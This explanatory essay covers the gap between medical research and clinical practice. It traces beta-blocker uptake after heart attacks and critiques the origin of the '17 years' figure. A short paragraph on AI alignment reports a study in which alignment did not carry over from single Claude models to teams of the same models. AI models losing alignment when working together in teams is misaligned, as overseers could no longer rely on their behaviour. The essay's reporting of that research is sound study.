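# The research-to-practice gap in medicine, implementation science, and what carries over to AI alignment

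## What it means for a medical finding to reach practice

The research-to-practice gap is the difference between the care that good evidence supports and the care patients routinely receive. Researchers have documented it across countries, specialities and kinds of clinic. Some doctors have not heard of a finding, some doubt that it applies to their patients, and some accept it but forget to apply it on a busy ward. The number of years a finding takes to reach practice depends on which event is chosen as the start and, even more, on which is chosen as the end. Beta blockers after a heart attack illustrate this well because organisations in the United States spent more than a decade counting who received them.

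### One treatment from trial to routine use

Beta blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. By the mid-1970s doctors commonly prescribed them for angina, the chest pain of coronary heart disease, and several small trials suggested that they might also keep people alive after a heart attack. Those trials were too small to settle the question, so the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored a large randomised trial. A randomised trial assigns people, or whole clinics, to a treatment or a comparison by chance, because doctors who choose for themselves tend to give a drug to patients who would have done better anyway.

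NHLBI's *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)* describes a trial in which investigators gave 3,837 people aged 30 to 69 either the beta blocker propranolol or a placebo, starting 5 to 21 days after a heart attack. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Over an average of 24 months, 7.2% of the propranolol group died, against 9.8% of the placebo group, or about one death avoided for every 38 people treated. The organisers stopped the trial nine months early and published the results in *JAMA* in 1982. They recommended at least three years of propranolol for patients with no medical reason to avoid it.

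Few doctors change their prescribing because of a single paper, and the usual next step is a review that pools all the trials. Howard and Ellerbeck (2000), in *Optimizing Beta-Blocker Use After Myocardial Infarction*, relied on a 1985 overview for their estimate that beta-blockers cut deaths, repeat heart attacks and sudden deaths by about 20 to 30 percent. A later systematic review in the BMJ, *β Blockade after myocardial infarction* (1999), put the reduction in the odds of death at 23% in long-term trials. It estimated that doctors had to treat 42 people for two years to avoid one death, which is close to what the 1982 trial implies. It also concluded that doctors were underusing the drugs and that this led to avoidable deaths.

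Reviews feed into a guideline, a published set of recommendations for care. In 1996, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology issued a guideline for heart attacks that stressed beta blockers. Two bodies then turned the recommendation into a measure of quality by reporting the share of suitable patients who received the drug. One was the agency that ran Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The other was the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which evaluates health plans.

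Adoption is the decision by a clinician or organisation to start using a practice. Adopting beta blockers after a heart attack required no new equipment or skills, and the drug cost a pharmacist about $20 a month in 2000, but uptake was still slow. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cooperative Cardiovascular Project* (2010) summarises a Medicare programme that checked the records of heart attack patients. Among 45,308 patients with no contraindication, 22,665, or about half, left hospital with a beta blocker. The figure was published in 1998 but describes patients from around 1995, thirteen years after the trial.

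A newer count soon followed. Jencks, Cuerdon and colleagues (2000), in *Quality of Medical Care Delivered to Medicare Beneficiaries*, had reviewers read up to 850 heart attack records per state, mostly from 1998, and leave out patients with a contraindication. In the median state 72% of the rest had a prescription at discharge, according to the list of results in *Process of Care Measurements for Medicare Quality of Care* (2000). Implementation researchers usually report such a change as an absolute improvement, the rise in the share of patients receiving recommended care, in percentage points. Here it is about 22 points. The same change is a 44% increase in relative terms, which sounds more impressive and tells a patient less. (The two counts used different samples, so 22 is approximate.)

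Privately insured survivors did even better, with 98% receiving a prescription on leaving hospital in 2006. About two-thirds of US patients received one when the NCQA began measuring in 1996. The NCQA retired the measure on May 8, 2007, because it was no longer needed, according to Thomas Lee's essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, excerpted in Running Hospital's *Three for the Road* (2007).

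It is harder to say what deserves the credit. The National Quality Forum's *Good measures improve clinical care* gives much of it to measurement, but the forum endorses quality measures, and the guideline, the reviews and the publicity all encouraged the same change in the same years. Some independent evidence does support the role of measurement, since in 1995 care appeared to be better in the Cooperative Cardiovascular Project's pilot states than in the rest of the country.

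### Correct delivery and continued use

A patient who is prescribed a treatment may not get it as the trial tested it. Fidelity is how closely a practice is carried out as it was designed and tested. For propranolol, that meant taking 180 or 240 mg a day for years, with the dose adjusted to the level of drug in the blood. The NCQA's measure recorded whether a patient had a prescription within seven days of discharge, so patients who were prescribed a token dose or never took the drug counted the same as those who took the full dose.

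The success looked weakest in continued use. Lee, who co-chaired the NCQA's measurement committee, wrote that for this treatment "the U.S. health care system has become reliable". MDedge's *Outpatient Use of Beta-Blockers to Be Measured* presented that remark alongside the NCQA's own figures, which showed that 72% of privately insured patients were still taking the drug six months after the heart attack, as were 70% of those in Medicare plans and 68% of those in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. James Dove, then president of the American College of Cardiology, said that some patients stop because they cannot afford the drug, and others because they forget it, fear side effects or feel better. Sweden shows a similar pattern over a longer period. *Pharmacological treatment after a first myocardial infarction in Sweden*, which covers 2006 to 2022, found that 68.0% of patients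 filled a beta-blocker prescription after the heart attack and that use fell after the first two years.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

Some doctors who held back beta blockers in the 1980s and 1990s had defensible reasons. Efficacy is whether a treatment works under trial conditions, while effectiveness is whether it works in ordinary care, with ordinary patients and lapses. The 1982 trial took nobody over 69, while most heart attack patients in Medicare are 65 or older. In one study that Howard and Ellerbeck cite, 80% of them also had a condition such as diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Beta blockers can worsen heart failure and hide the warning signs of low blood sugar. A doctor treating a 78-year-old with diabetes could fairly object that the trial had not tested the drug on patients like her.

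Accounts differ even on propranolol's side effects. Howard and Ellerbeck write that tiredness was not significantly more common on the drug than on placebo in the 1982 trial, while the NHLBI's account of the trial lists it among the problems that occurred more often on the drug.

Most of the evidence on survival, though, contradicted the cautious doctors. In pooled trials of beta blockers in patients up to age 75, deaths fell by 40% among the older patients and by 28% among the younger ones. The same relative reduction in risk also saves more lives among patients at higher risk. A drug that cuts the risk of death by a quarter saves two people in a hundred if eight would otherwise have died, and five in a hundred if twenty would have. The frail patients from whom doctors withheld beta blockers were often the ones who stood to benefit most.

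Studies of ordinary care also linked beta blockers to lower mortality, but they deserve less weight because patients were not randomly assigned to treatment. Among Medicare patients aged 65 or over, those on beta blockers died 14% to 43% less often, depending on the study. Part of such a difference comes from which patients get the drug. In *β-Blockers and Mortality After Acute Myocardial Infarction in Patients Without Heart Failure*, a study of 179,810 survivors, patients who went without beta blockers were on average five years older, and 20.6% of them had asthma or chronic lung disease, compared with 7.8% of those who received the drug. Statistical adjustment removes some of the resulting bias but may not remove all of it.

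A treatment's effectiveness can also change as ordinary care changes. Hospitals now routinely reopen blocked arteries, which they did not do when the 1982 trial enrolled its patients. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, reviews the recent trials by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. Patients below 50% still benefit from beta-blockers. Patients at 50% or above who have no other reason to take the drug do not measurably benefit. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes a pooled analysis of 17,801 such patients that found no significant difference in deaths, heart attacks or heart failure. US guidelines issued in 2025 kept the old recommendation, and Jernberg argues that they should change. If they do, many of the patients whom the old quality measure counted as successes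 would no longer count as eligible.

### Where the clock stops

"In practice" can therefore mean several things, and each gives a different delay for the same drug. The table counts from the 1982 publication.

| What counts as "in practice" | When the US got there | Years after 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Some doctors prescribe it after a heart attack | about 1982 | close to 0 |
| A national guideline recommends it | 1996 at the latest | 14 at most |
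| Half of eligible Medicare patients leave hospital with it | about 1995 | about 13 |
| Nearly all privately insured patients leave hospital with it | 2006 | about 24 |
| Nearly all privately insured patients still take it after six months | not by 2006 | more than 24 |

Nobody recorded the first such prescription, so the top row is an inference from the fact that doctors already had the drug available for angina. The starting point also matters, since counting from the 1985 overview instead of the trial cuts the time to reach half of patients from thirteen years to ten.

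The share also depends on who counts as eligible. Stephen Gottlieb of the University of Maryland found that only 34% of patients left hospital with a prescription, in a study summarised in *Beta blockers*. His sample included people with conditions that doctors usually treated as contraindications. Leaving them out raises the share, as in the Cooperative Cardiovascular Project, where it was 50%. Neither choice is wrong, but leaving them out means assuming that doctors were right about who should avoid the drug, which Gottlieb disputed.

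Published estimates of delay have the same problem. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but could compare few of them because they timed different stretches of the path. Only one measured the delay until use in practice, and most stopped sooner, at a publication, a guideline or a drug's approval. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) points out that the popular figure of seventeen years also changes with the benchmark.

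### The field that studies the gap

Implementation science is the study of methods that get proven practices into routine use. It took shape in the early 2000s, when researchers in many specialities were working on the slow uptake of such practices and publishing in scattered journals. The journal *Implementation Science* gave them a shared place to publish in February 2006. Its opening editorial, *Welcome to Implementation Science* (Eccles and Mittman, 2006), supplied the definition that most later authors quote. Public funding also grew. In *Implementation science in cancer prevention and control*, Neta, Sanchez and colleagues (2015) counted four grants for such work from the US National Cancer Institute in 2003 and fifteen in 2012.

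Implementation science is based on the premise that good evidence does not spread by itself, and that researchers can test ways of spreading it much as they test drugs. A trial might assign some hospitals to send doctors reminders and others to carry on as usual, then compare how many patients receive the recommended treatment. Such a trial tests whether the reminders work, because the treatment's benefit is already established.

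Implementation scientists have names for each of the stages in the beta-blocker story, including adoption, fidelity, penetration (the share of eligible patients who actually get a practice) and sustainability (whether it lasts). Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, reviewed 400 studies and found that 52.1% examined acceptability, roughly whether the people involved liked the practice. Fidelity was examined in 39.3% and adoption in 26.5%. Only 16.0% looked at penetration and 15.8% at sustainability, which determine whether patients benefit for long. Two-thirds of the studies observed what happened without testing a way to change it.

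Some people who work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, now look to this field because their methods also have to get from experiments into systems that people use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability and found that leading companies' research increasingly concentrates on work done before a system's release. Something like the difference between efficacy and effectiveness has also appeared in alignment. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models and found that the alignment a single model gets from training does not automatically carry over to a team of the same models. Naming one model as safety lead and giving the whole team a shared safety document restored the alignment.

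## Where the seventeen-year figure comes from and what it can support

People who write about the research-to-practice gap usually quote one delay for all of medicine, seventeen years. For beta blockers alone, the delay ranges from almost nothing to more than 24 years, depending on the endpoint chosen. The seventeen-year figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000), a six-page paper largely about how computers could bring evidence to doctors. The calculation takes up one paragraph and a table.

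### How Balas and Boren got to seventeen

Balas and Boren picked nine procedures that doctors should offer routinely, such as flu vaccination and mammography. For each one they found a current rate of use and a landmark trial, which they treated as the starting point. They divided the rate by the number of years since the trial. For example, beta blockers after a heart attack had reached 61.9% of patients about fifteen years after the 1982 trial, a gain of roughly 4.1 percentage points a year. The mean across the nine procedures was 3.2 points a year. At that speed, a practice that starts at zero needs 15.6 years to reach 50%, their chosen endpoint.

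The table below redoes Balas and Boren's calculation. They printed the trial years and the rates of use but not the year of each rate, so the years in brackets are those of the sources they cite. These years reproduce their mean of 3.2, so they are probably the ones Balas and Boren used.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use (year) | Points gained per year | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
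| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 17.6 |
| Diabetic eye examination | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 20.8 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26.4 |
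| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28.1 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45.0 |

Balas and Boren split the 15.6 years from a trial's publication to use in half of patients into two parts. Drawing on earlier studies, including one of how long experts took to recommend proven heart attack treatments, they took 6.3 years as the minimum time for a trial to reach reviews and textbooks. Subtracting this from 15.6 left 9.3 years for doctors to act on the reviews and textbooks, an interval nobody measured directly.

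The count has to begin before publication to get from 15.6 to 17 years. Morris and colleagues describe the total as running from the submission of a paper to a journal until use in practice, so the extra year or so is the time a paper spends with editors, reviewers and printers. Balas and Boren therefore reached 17 by adding separate estimates, not by timing a set of findings from journal to clinic.

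### Testing the number against its own table

Taken one at a time, the nine procedures need between 8.5 and 45 years to reach 50%. The mean of the nine times is about 20 years, well above 15.6, and the difference comes purely from the order of the arithmetic. Suppose one practice gains 10 points a year and another gains 1. They reach 50% after 5 and 50 years, which averages out at 27.5. Their mean speed is 5.5 points a year, though, and at that speed 50% takes only 9 years. Averaging the speeds first, as Balas and Boren did, gives the slow practices too little weight. (The median of the nine times is 17.6, so someone determined to defend seventeen could do it that way, but adding the publishing time would then bring the total to about 19.)

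The method also extrapolates use in a straight line from zero. For beta blockers the line fits surprisingly well. A rise of 4.1 points a year from 1982 gives 99% by 2006, and the NCQA's figure for privately insured patients that year was 98%. The line fits much worse for clot-dissolving drugs. Their "current" rate of 20% comes from a 1989 press release announcing the US drug regulator's approval of one such drug, so the figure was already eleven years old when Balas and Boren published. They say experts took 13 years after the favourable trials to recommend these drugs. Use had probably only begun to climb in 1989, and a line through that point reaches 50% in 2016. Dropping the row for these drugs cuts the 15.6 years to 14.5.

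Not every practice started from zero use, either. The years for flu vaccination are counted from a 1968 landmark paper that compared a live vaccine with a killed one, so at least one vaccine already existed. Doctors were likewise giving beta blockers for angina before 1982.

Another row appears to contain an error. The table dates the diabetic foot-care trial to 1993, but the paper's reference list dates it to 1989. If 1989 is correct, foot care gains 2.2 points a year instead of 4, the mean speed drops to 3.0, and the time to 50% rises from 15.6 years to 16.7. Changing one date moves the estimate by more than a year, so nine data points can't support much precision.

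The choice of landmark is also open to argument. The landmark trial for the eye examination tested laser treatment for advanced diabetic eye disease, and the one for cholesterol screening tested whether lowering cholesterol prevents heart disease. Both results are good reasons to look for patients who need treatment, but neither trial tested the examination or screening whose use the table counts. The landmark for mammography is a report on deaths ten to fourteen years after screening, and counting from the trial's earlier results would give a longer delay.

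Balas and Boren asked whether 50% was an acceptable mark of success. It is a generous threshold, and the estimated gap depends heavily on it. At 3.2 points a year, a practice reaches a quarter of patients in about 8 years and four-fifths in 25 years. Five of the nine procedures had not reached 50% at the time, so their times to 50% are projections.

The paper gives no reason for choosing these nine. Seven of them are vaccinations, screening tests or check-ups, which people have to turn up for while feeling well, and none is an operation. They are unlikely to represent medical research in general.

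The table can support a narrower but still troubling claim that doesn't depend on an average. In the United States in the 1990s, several practices backed by trials reached fewer than 40% of the people who should have received them, in some cases two decades after the trial.

### The 14 percent

The 17-year figure is usually cited with a second number, 14%, which is also credited to Balas and Boren. *Optimizing Cancer Care Delivery through Implementation Science*, for example, repeats the suggestion that it takes an average of 17 years for 14% of original research to enter routine practice. The 14% figure does not appear in the running text of the 2000 paper, and Balas and Boren did not take a sample of findings and count how many of them doctors eventually used.

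The small share of research said to reach practice probably comes from multiplying losses at successive steps. Several of the studies that Balas and Boren cite alongside the seventeen years deal with such losses: trials that are never published, journals' reluctance to publish null results, and trials that a database search fails to find. Modest losses can easily produce a small share, since losing about 40% of the material at each of four steps leaves 13%. But the calculation is valid only if the losses are independent and apply to the same body of research, which is doubtful because the studies covered subjects as different as liver disease and drug use in pregnancy.

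A more basic objection is that much research should not change practice. If a trial finds a drug no better than placebo, doctors should carry on without it, and an early study of a treatment that later fails should not change care either. A calculation that treats every lost paper as a lost benefit will therefore make the system look worse than it is. Losing null results does cause harm, because the published record then makes treatments look better than they are, but that is a separate problem from slow uptake.

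### How the number spread

The Institute of Medicine, an influential US advisory body, repeated the seventeen-year figure in its 2001 report on the quality of American health care, and many people came to credit the Institute with the finding. The patient advocate e-Patient Dave, who had been using the figure in talks, went looking for its source. His blog post *17 years for new medical practices to be adopted* (2013) described the Balas and Boren paper as an Institute publication. A reader then pointed him to an essay that credited a 2003 Institute report and a 2001 article by Balas. That article only cited the 2000 paper, so the seemingly separate sources all traced back to Balas and Boren.

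The meaning of the figure also changed. In that essay, the seventeen years run from a "significant discovery" to adoption in routine care. Balas and Boren started from a paper already submitted to a journal, which may come decades after the discovery, and stopped when the practice reached half of patients. *Supporting translation of research evidence into practice*, a 2023 review, describes the 14 percent as the result of a study carried out "over a period of 17 years". Balas and Boren describe no such study. The reviewers, or someone they relied on, mistook the length of the delay for the length of the research.

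By April 2025, other papers had cited Balas and Boren 2,237 times. Thomson and colleagues sorted the 135 English-language articles citing it from 2024 and early 2025 by what they cited it for. Of these, 77 repeated the seventeen-year figure, and another 28 cited the paper for the general point that implementation takes too long. Some of the 77 presented the figure as if it were a recent estimate.

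Thomson and colleagues want their field to stop using the seventeen-year figure. They argue that the paper gives a more qualified picture than the slogan, that its evidence is too old, and that nobody has established how fast implementation should be, since some delay is useful. The argument from age is weaker than it sounds. Smartphones and social media have changed how news reaches doctors, but hearing about a finding is only one of the steps, and whether the whole path is now shorter needs to be measured. Their reading of the paper may also be wrong. They take the seventeen years to be the average of several earlier studies, with the nine procedures as a separate analysis, whereas Morris and colleagues take it to be a sum of stages. The numbers fit a sum, since the 15.6 years from the nine procedures plus the time to publish comes to about 17.

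### Other answers of seventeen

Morris and colleagues' review found two more seventeen-year figures, each for a different interval. Grant and colleagues (2003) started from advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the research papers behind them back through four generations of citations. The citations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs open, 21 years for feeding through a vein, and 17 years for each of the other three advances. These spans run from one set of papers to another, so they don't include the time an advance took to reach ordinary wards. The third figure, from Wratschko's 2009 book on the pharmaceutical industry, is the upper end of a range for the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

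Morris and colleagues suggest that the three estimates may match because citation indexes, other records and people's memories do not reach back far enough to reveal very long delays. If so, the usual methods cannot detect delays beyond a certain length, and averages near that limit will tend to look alike, so their agreement would be weak confirmation of the figure.

Morris and colleagues also thought that Balas and Boren had understated their own total. The heart attack study behind the review stage gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Balas and Boren used the low end. Using the whole range, Morris and colleagues changed 17 years to between 17 and 23. This correction does not quite work, because Balas and Boren found the uptake stage by subtracting the review stage from 15.6, so a longer review stage shortens the uptake stage and leaves the total unchanged. If a trial needs 13 years to get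 into reviews and textbooks, doctors need only two or three more to act on them, and a health system that wants to speed things up should put its money into faster reviews. If the stages instead take 6.3 and 9.3 years, the larger delay is in uptake by doctors, and the calculation does not show which split is correct.

The lag that a funder takes from the literature strongly affects its estimate of whether research paid off. Morris and colleagues use an estimate, which two of them had helped to produce, of what Britain gained from public and charitable research on heart disease between 1975 and 2005. Assuming a 17-year lag, every £1 invested brought health gains equivalent to an income of 9p a year for ever. The figure rises to 13p with a 10-year lag and falls to 6p with a 25-year lag, because benefits that arrive later are worth less. Gains to the wider economy added another 30p.

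There are many lags to choose from. *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues, 2026) lists several published estimates, and Hopkin's *Drugs Move Slowly through Development Pipeline* reports another from a study in *Science*. The table compares some of them.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
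| First finding that a compound might be useful | First publication showing that it works in patients | 24 on average | Hopkin |
| Research that made a drug possible | The drug reaches the market | 11 to 67, mean 28 | Alper and colleagues |
| Start of testing in people | US approval of the drug | About 8 | Morris and colleagues |
| Publication of research on various conditions | A guideline cites it | 0 to 49, median 8 | Alper and colleagues |
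| Publication of research on heart disease | A guideline cites it | 9 to 14, mean 13 | Alper and colleagues |

None of these five estimates measures the time until patients receive the treatment. Morris and colleagues point out that the error can go either way. An estimate that ends at a guideline leaves out the years doctors take to follow it, but doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before any guideline mentions it, and then the guideline date overstates the delay.

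### Measurements since 2011

Hanney and colleagues (2015) tried to map the path from laboratory to clinic more accurately than a single line does. They reconstructed the histories of seven treatments and programmes in heart disease and mental health, including two drugs, a screening programme and talking therapy for depression. They plotted each history on a grid with parallel tracks for discovery, trials in people, research reviews, policy and clinical practice, because work on one track often begins before work on another has finished.

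They counted a stage as over when the next one began. In screening for swollen arteries in the abdomen, for example, a community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial was already under way in 1989. The community study therefore counted as five years of delay, although it took seven. Adding up the full length of every stage would count the two-year overlap twice.

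Measured this way, the time from discovery to widespread use ran from 18 years, for early treatment of schizophrenia, to 54 years, for smoking reduction. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* (Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues, 2025) quotes this range as evidence of how widely delays vary. Much of the variation reflects the starting points Hanney's team chose. For smoking, they could have chosen either the first evidence that smoking causes disease or the much later evidence on passive smoking. They also argued for calling the total "elapsed time" and keeping "lag" for avoidable delay, since trials of safety and effectiveness take years for good reason. Seven cases cannot give an average for medicine, and Hanney and colleagues did not offer one.

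Khan and colleagues came closest to repeating what Balas and Boren did. *So what?* (Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khan's team measured the time from publication to implementation for five cancer control practices. The mean was 15 years, with a range from 13 years for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 years for mammography. The other three practices were bowel cancer screening, vaccination against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, and a combined test for that virus.

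The mean of 15 years is close to the 2000 figure of 15.6, which is fair evidence that preventive care in this area takes more than a decade to spread. But the averages probably agree by luck, because the two studies differ by about a factor of two on mammography, the one practice they clearly share. Khan and colleagues gave it 21 years, and Balas and Boren's table implies fewer than 11. Averages also hide differences between patients. *Development of an implementation science informed "Test Evidence Transition" program* describes a 2021 cancer study, apparently the one by Khan and colleagues, that found different speeds of implementation by race and ethnicity.

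The shortest estimates come from German cancer care. Borchert and colleagues used software to match clinical trials with the updates that the German Guideline Program in Oncology issued between 2022 and 2024. They found 22 newly recommended treatments and checked each by hand. The time from the start of a treatment's first trial in people to its recommendation averaged about nine years, and the longest was almost 21. The trials took up most of that time. Recommendations followed publication by an average of 1.7 years when they rested on a phase III trial, the large final test of a treatment, and by three years when they rested only on smaller, earlier trials.

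The 1.7-year average can be compared with Balas and Boren's 6.3 years because both measure the time from a published trial to expert advice. The comparison suggests that this interval can be far shorter than it was for heart attacks in the 1970s and 1980s. It is less clear how far the result extends, because guideline groups in cancer watch for new trials, and the sample could not include treatments that no guideline had yet picked up. The interval also varied widely. One guideline included a trial almost 12 years after its publication, while a few recommended a treatment before the trial's results were out. Borchert and colleagues tracked treatments only as far as the recommendation, so their study cannot show how many German patients received them.

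Alper and colleagues want a method that others can repeat every few years. Their 2026 paper is a protocol, a plan published before the work is done. They will take 159 articles on trials of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production in patients with chronic kidney disease. For each trial, they will record the date the results first became public, whether in a journal, in a trial registry or as a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). They will then follow citations forward to the first recommendation that drew on those results through a systematic search of the evidence. Because they start from the first public result, a long wait at a journal will count as part of the delay, unlike in most of the older studies.

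The protocol lists its limits. One group of drugs for one disease cannot represent all of medicine, and a recommendation is a stand-in for actual use. All 159 articles come from a set that guideline writers had already gathered, so the sample leaves out trials that guidelines ignored. The foundation behind the study exists to speed up the process the study measures, and Alper owns a company that makes software for that purpose.

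The sample also creates a problem for a planned comparison of trials published before 2000, from 2000 to 2011, from 2012 to 2019 and after 2019. It includes only trials that a guideline has already used, so a 1995 trial could be included even if it took 25 years to reach a guideline, while a 2020 trial could be included only if it took a few years. Recent trials will therefore seem to reach guidelines faster even if nothing has changed. The comparison will be informative only if later versions of the study also follow trials that no guideline has yet used.

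## The two blocks between the laboratory and routine care

Published estimates of the delay differ partly because findings stall at more than one stage, and for different reasons. Around 2000, many American scientists and officials worried that a generation of discoveries had brought patients too little benefit, and that June a Clinical Research Roundtable began meeting at the Institute of Medicine to address the problem. Sung, Crowley and colleagues (2003), in *Central challenges facing the national clinical research enterprise*, described two "translational blocks" where findings stall. The laboratory block lies between a discovery in basic science and the first tests in people, and the practice block lies between studies in people and everyday care.

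Woolf (2008), in *The Meaning of Translational Research and Why It Matters*, complained that "translational research" had come to mean work on either block, although the two kinds of work have little in common. Work on the laboratory block ends with a new treatment, such as a drug, and needs molecular biologists, well-equipped laboratories and staff who can run early trials. Work on the practice block starts once that treatment exists. It takes place in ordinary clinics and needs people who understand epidemiology, psychology, finance and how organisations change.

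### Dividing the path more finely

Researchers often label the two blocks T1 and T2. In *Practice-Based Research* (2007), Westfall, Mold and Fagnan, who all worked in research networks of family or rural practices, thought that T2 combined two separate jobs. The first is to turn trial results into reviews and guidelines, and the second is to find out how to make the recommendations work in an ordinary clinic. They called the second job T3 and wanted researchers to do much of it inside those clinics.

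Westfall and colleagues reasoned that most trials happen away from where most patients get care. According to *A National Survey of Primary Care* (2007), academic medical centres carry out most research but treat fewer than 1% of the Americans who visit a doctor, and their studies often leave out older people and people with several conditions. In one study that Westfall and colleagues cite, only 13% of patients with symptoms such as coughs and sore throats were eligible for the care in a guideline on those infections, so even doctors who knew the guideline could not have applied it to most of these patients.

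*The continuum of translation research in genomic medicine* (Khoury, Gwinn and colleagues, 2007) divided the path into four phases arranged around guidelines. It illustrated each phase with BRCA mutations, inherited changes that raise the risk of breast cancer. T1 research tests whether the mutations are associated with the disease, and T2 measures how well a positive test predicts it in women at risk. T3 measures how many of the women whose family history qualifies them get the test, and examines what stops the others. T4 examines whether testing healthy women reduces breast cancer or improves outcomes. This question is easy to neglect, but a test can be accurate and widely used without benefiting anyone.

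| Step | Sung and Woolf | Westfall | Khoury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory finding to first tests in people | T1 | T1 | T1 |
| Trial results to a guideline | T2 | T2 | T2 |
| Guideline to routine care | T2 | T3 | T3 |
| Routine care to better health in the population | no label | no label | T4 |

The labels make studies harder to compare. For example, a trial of reminders for doctors is T2 research in Woolf's scheme and T3 in Khoury's.

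Khoury and colleagues estimated that no more than 3% of published human genetics research went beyond T1. The estimate is rough because they did not check the results of their database searches by hand. Genetics was also a young field in 2007, and a young field will have more discoveries than guidelines even if nothing blocks discoveries from becoming guidelines.

### Why laboratory findings stall

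The best-known evidence on losses comes from *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003), which tracked 101 articles published in six major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. Each clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. About two decades later, researchers had tested 27 of these in a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five were in licensed use and one was in wide use.

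74 of the 101 never reached a published randomised trial, and another 14 had a favourable trial but no licence. These losses are heavy, but authors have reasons to mention a cure in a basic science paper, so some of the 101 promises were probably never serious. The follow-up of 20 to 24 years was also short for research of this kind, so a few of the findings may have reached patients later.

A 2008 study by the same group estimated how long the successes take. The group started with treatments claimed to work in at least one paper cited 1,000 times or more, then traced each back to the first publication or patent describing how to make or isolate the substance. The median gap between the two was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years. Hopkin's 24-year average comes from this study, which David Gorski, a cancer surgeon and researcher, quotes at length on Science-Based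 Medicine.

The median gap was 44 years for treatments that later studies contradicted or found to be weaker than claimed, and 17 years for the rest. (The unrounded figure is 16.5, and it measures something different from the other 17-year figures.) Vitamin E and oestrogens, for example, had been around for decades before observational studies in the 1990s credited them with implausibly large effects on survival. Part of the 24 years therefore reflects how long old substances had existed before somebody proposed a new use for them, not slow development. The study also started from influential papers, so it provides no evidence about findings that never led to one.

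Some findings stall at the laboratory block because they are wrong, and patients benefit when they do. Khoury and colleagues describe a literature full of small genetic studies whose promising results later studies failed to reproduce.

Cost stops other potential treatments. Woolf and Johnson (2005), in *The Break-Even Point*, cite a cost of about $800 million for each new drug and an estimate that one in 10,000 compounds the industry investigates becomes a drug. Woolf adds the difficulty of recruiting patients for trials and satisfying regulators. Regulation can slow a good treatment, but lightly regulated genetic tests reached customers quickly because they skipped the stage of checking whether they work. In 2007 the US drug regulator did not oversee most genetic tests, and seven companies were selling profiles based on 56 genes. For 24 of those genes nobody had published a pooled analysis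 of the evidence, and only a third of the other 32 showed a statistically significant link to disease.

Cases where no company expects to profit are harder to see, because a drug that nobody develops leaves few records. The 2008 study suggested that existing drugs may remain largely untested against uncommon and neglected diseases. Meanwhile, companies crowd into large markets. Woolf and Johnson cite a count in which only 22% of newly approved drugs were a significant improvement on those already on sale. They think AstraZeneca developed its cholesterol drug rosuvastatin more to compete with Pfizer's than to meet a need.

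### Why tested treatments stall

No doctor can read everything that might matter. Khoury and colleagues' search found 64,187 papers on human genetics published in 2006, about 176 a day, and only 34 practice guidelines to summarize them. Guidelines and reviews are meant to sort the research for doctors, but doctors still have the harder job of changing what happens in a fifteen-minute appointment.

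Woolf and Johnson list what goes wrong there. The patient may be unable to reach a clinic or explain the problem. The doctor may lack the time or knowledge to recognise that a treatment is due, or may forget it. The clinic may lack the staff, equipment or information to deliver it properly. Woolf and Johnson also report that patients often don't take cholesterol-lowering drugs because they don't know they need them or don't agree that they do. In 2005 at least 45 million Americans had no health insurance, so cost stopped some patients before they met any of these obstacles.

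Habit and organisational inertia harm care even where everyone accepts the evidence, and adopting a treatment quickly does not guarantee good care. After hospitals began giving a clot-dissolving drug for strokes, studies found that many did not follow national recommendations and that complication rates were unacceptably high.

A manufacturer has a reason to push a new drug through its trials, but no comparable organisation is responsible for making sure that every eligible patient gets an old one. Nobody weighs spending on drug development against spending on quality. Woolf and Johnson write that manufacturers decide how much to spend on developing drugs, while health system managers and government agencies decide how much to spend on quality.

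These obstacles have persisted. Woolf and Johnson cite a survey published in 2003 in which American patients received 55% of the care that experts recommended. About 60% of care still followed guidelines in 2020, according to *The three numbers you need to know about healthcare*, which draws on studies from the United States, England and Australia. The studies covered different countries and conditions, so the five-point difference is not evidence of improvement.

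### Better drugs or better delivery

Woolf and Johnson asked how much better a new drug would have to be to do more good than giving the old one to everybody who needs it. (They call the extent of delivery "fidelity", and mean by it both whether patients get a treatment and whether they get it properly.)

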